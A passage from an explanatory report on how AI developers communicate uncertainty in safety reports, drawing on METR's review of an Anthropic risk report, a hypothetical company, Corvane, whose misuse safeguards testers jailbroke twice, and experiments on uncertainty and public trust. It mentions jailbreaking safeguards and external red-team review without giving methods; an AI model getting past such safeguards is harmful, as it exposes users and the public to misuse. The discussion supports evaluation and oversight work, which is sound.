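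Brinsa also describes a difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

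Leaving out the uncertainty mattered because the estimate was so close to the limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Corvane would make the same mistake if it announced that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed when its estimate was 0.97% and could easily be wrong by half a percentage point.

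Outside review can also improve a company's own document. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report's public version. It included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews.

According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models for its November assessment. Reviewers of misuse safeguards can go further by attacking the safeguards. A firm that checks Corvane's table should reproduce the jailbreaks, choose some new attacks, and have the right to publish its conclusions even if Corvane dislikes them.

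### Whether readers notice uncertainty, and whether it costs trust

People often miss caveats. The Next Web considered the contractor gap the most serious item in Anthropic's August report, but the gap appeared in the report's fourth section, and most press coverage led with the misalignment rating. Important limits are harder to miss when they are in the main statement, as in Corvane's version for the public.

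van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested different wordings in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated how certain the number seemed and how far they trusted it and the people who produced it.

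The team combined the results of all four experiments. The table shows the effects compared with giving no uncertainty, in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
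| Numerical range beside the estimate | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit sentence without numbers | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range made people somewhat more aware of the uncertainty and reduced their trust very little, while a vague sentence reduced it much more. Adding just the word "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain the number seemed, so a company that writes "an estimated 99%" has probably not warned anyone.

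One of the experiments used immigration figures because people in the UK disagree strongly about immigration. Participants who favored immigration trusted the figures more, but both sides reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. This is some reassurance for companies writing about AI, which is also divisive.

The researchers then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" considered the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw only 3.9%, an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. The range had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

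*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same in a survey experiment with 10,519 people on COVID-19 statistics. Giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

Older studies were less consistent. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% took it as the opposite. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and reduced their trust in the information. Corvane therefore has good reason to keep the intervals in its table for the regulator and give the public simple counts.

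Even readers who understand a range may not notice how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of the uncertainty hardly changed. An official who sees "one per 83 to one per 2,500 hours" may also need a sentence explaining that the test was too small to distinguish a fairly weak safeguard from a strong one.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about AI companies. Most of the numbers were official statistics, produced by people with nothing to sell. Participants also read about imprecise estimates, whereas Corvane has to admit that testers beat its safeguard twice. None of these studies measured how such an admission affects trust or sales, and it may well reduce them more than a range does. Some of that loss would be justified, because a customer who believed that Corvane always refuses harmful requests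 trusted it too much.
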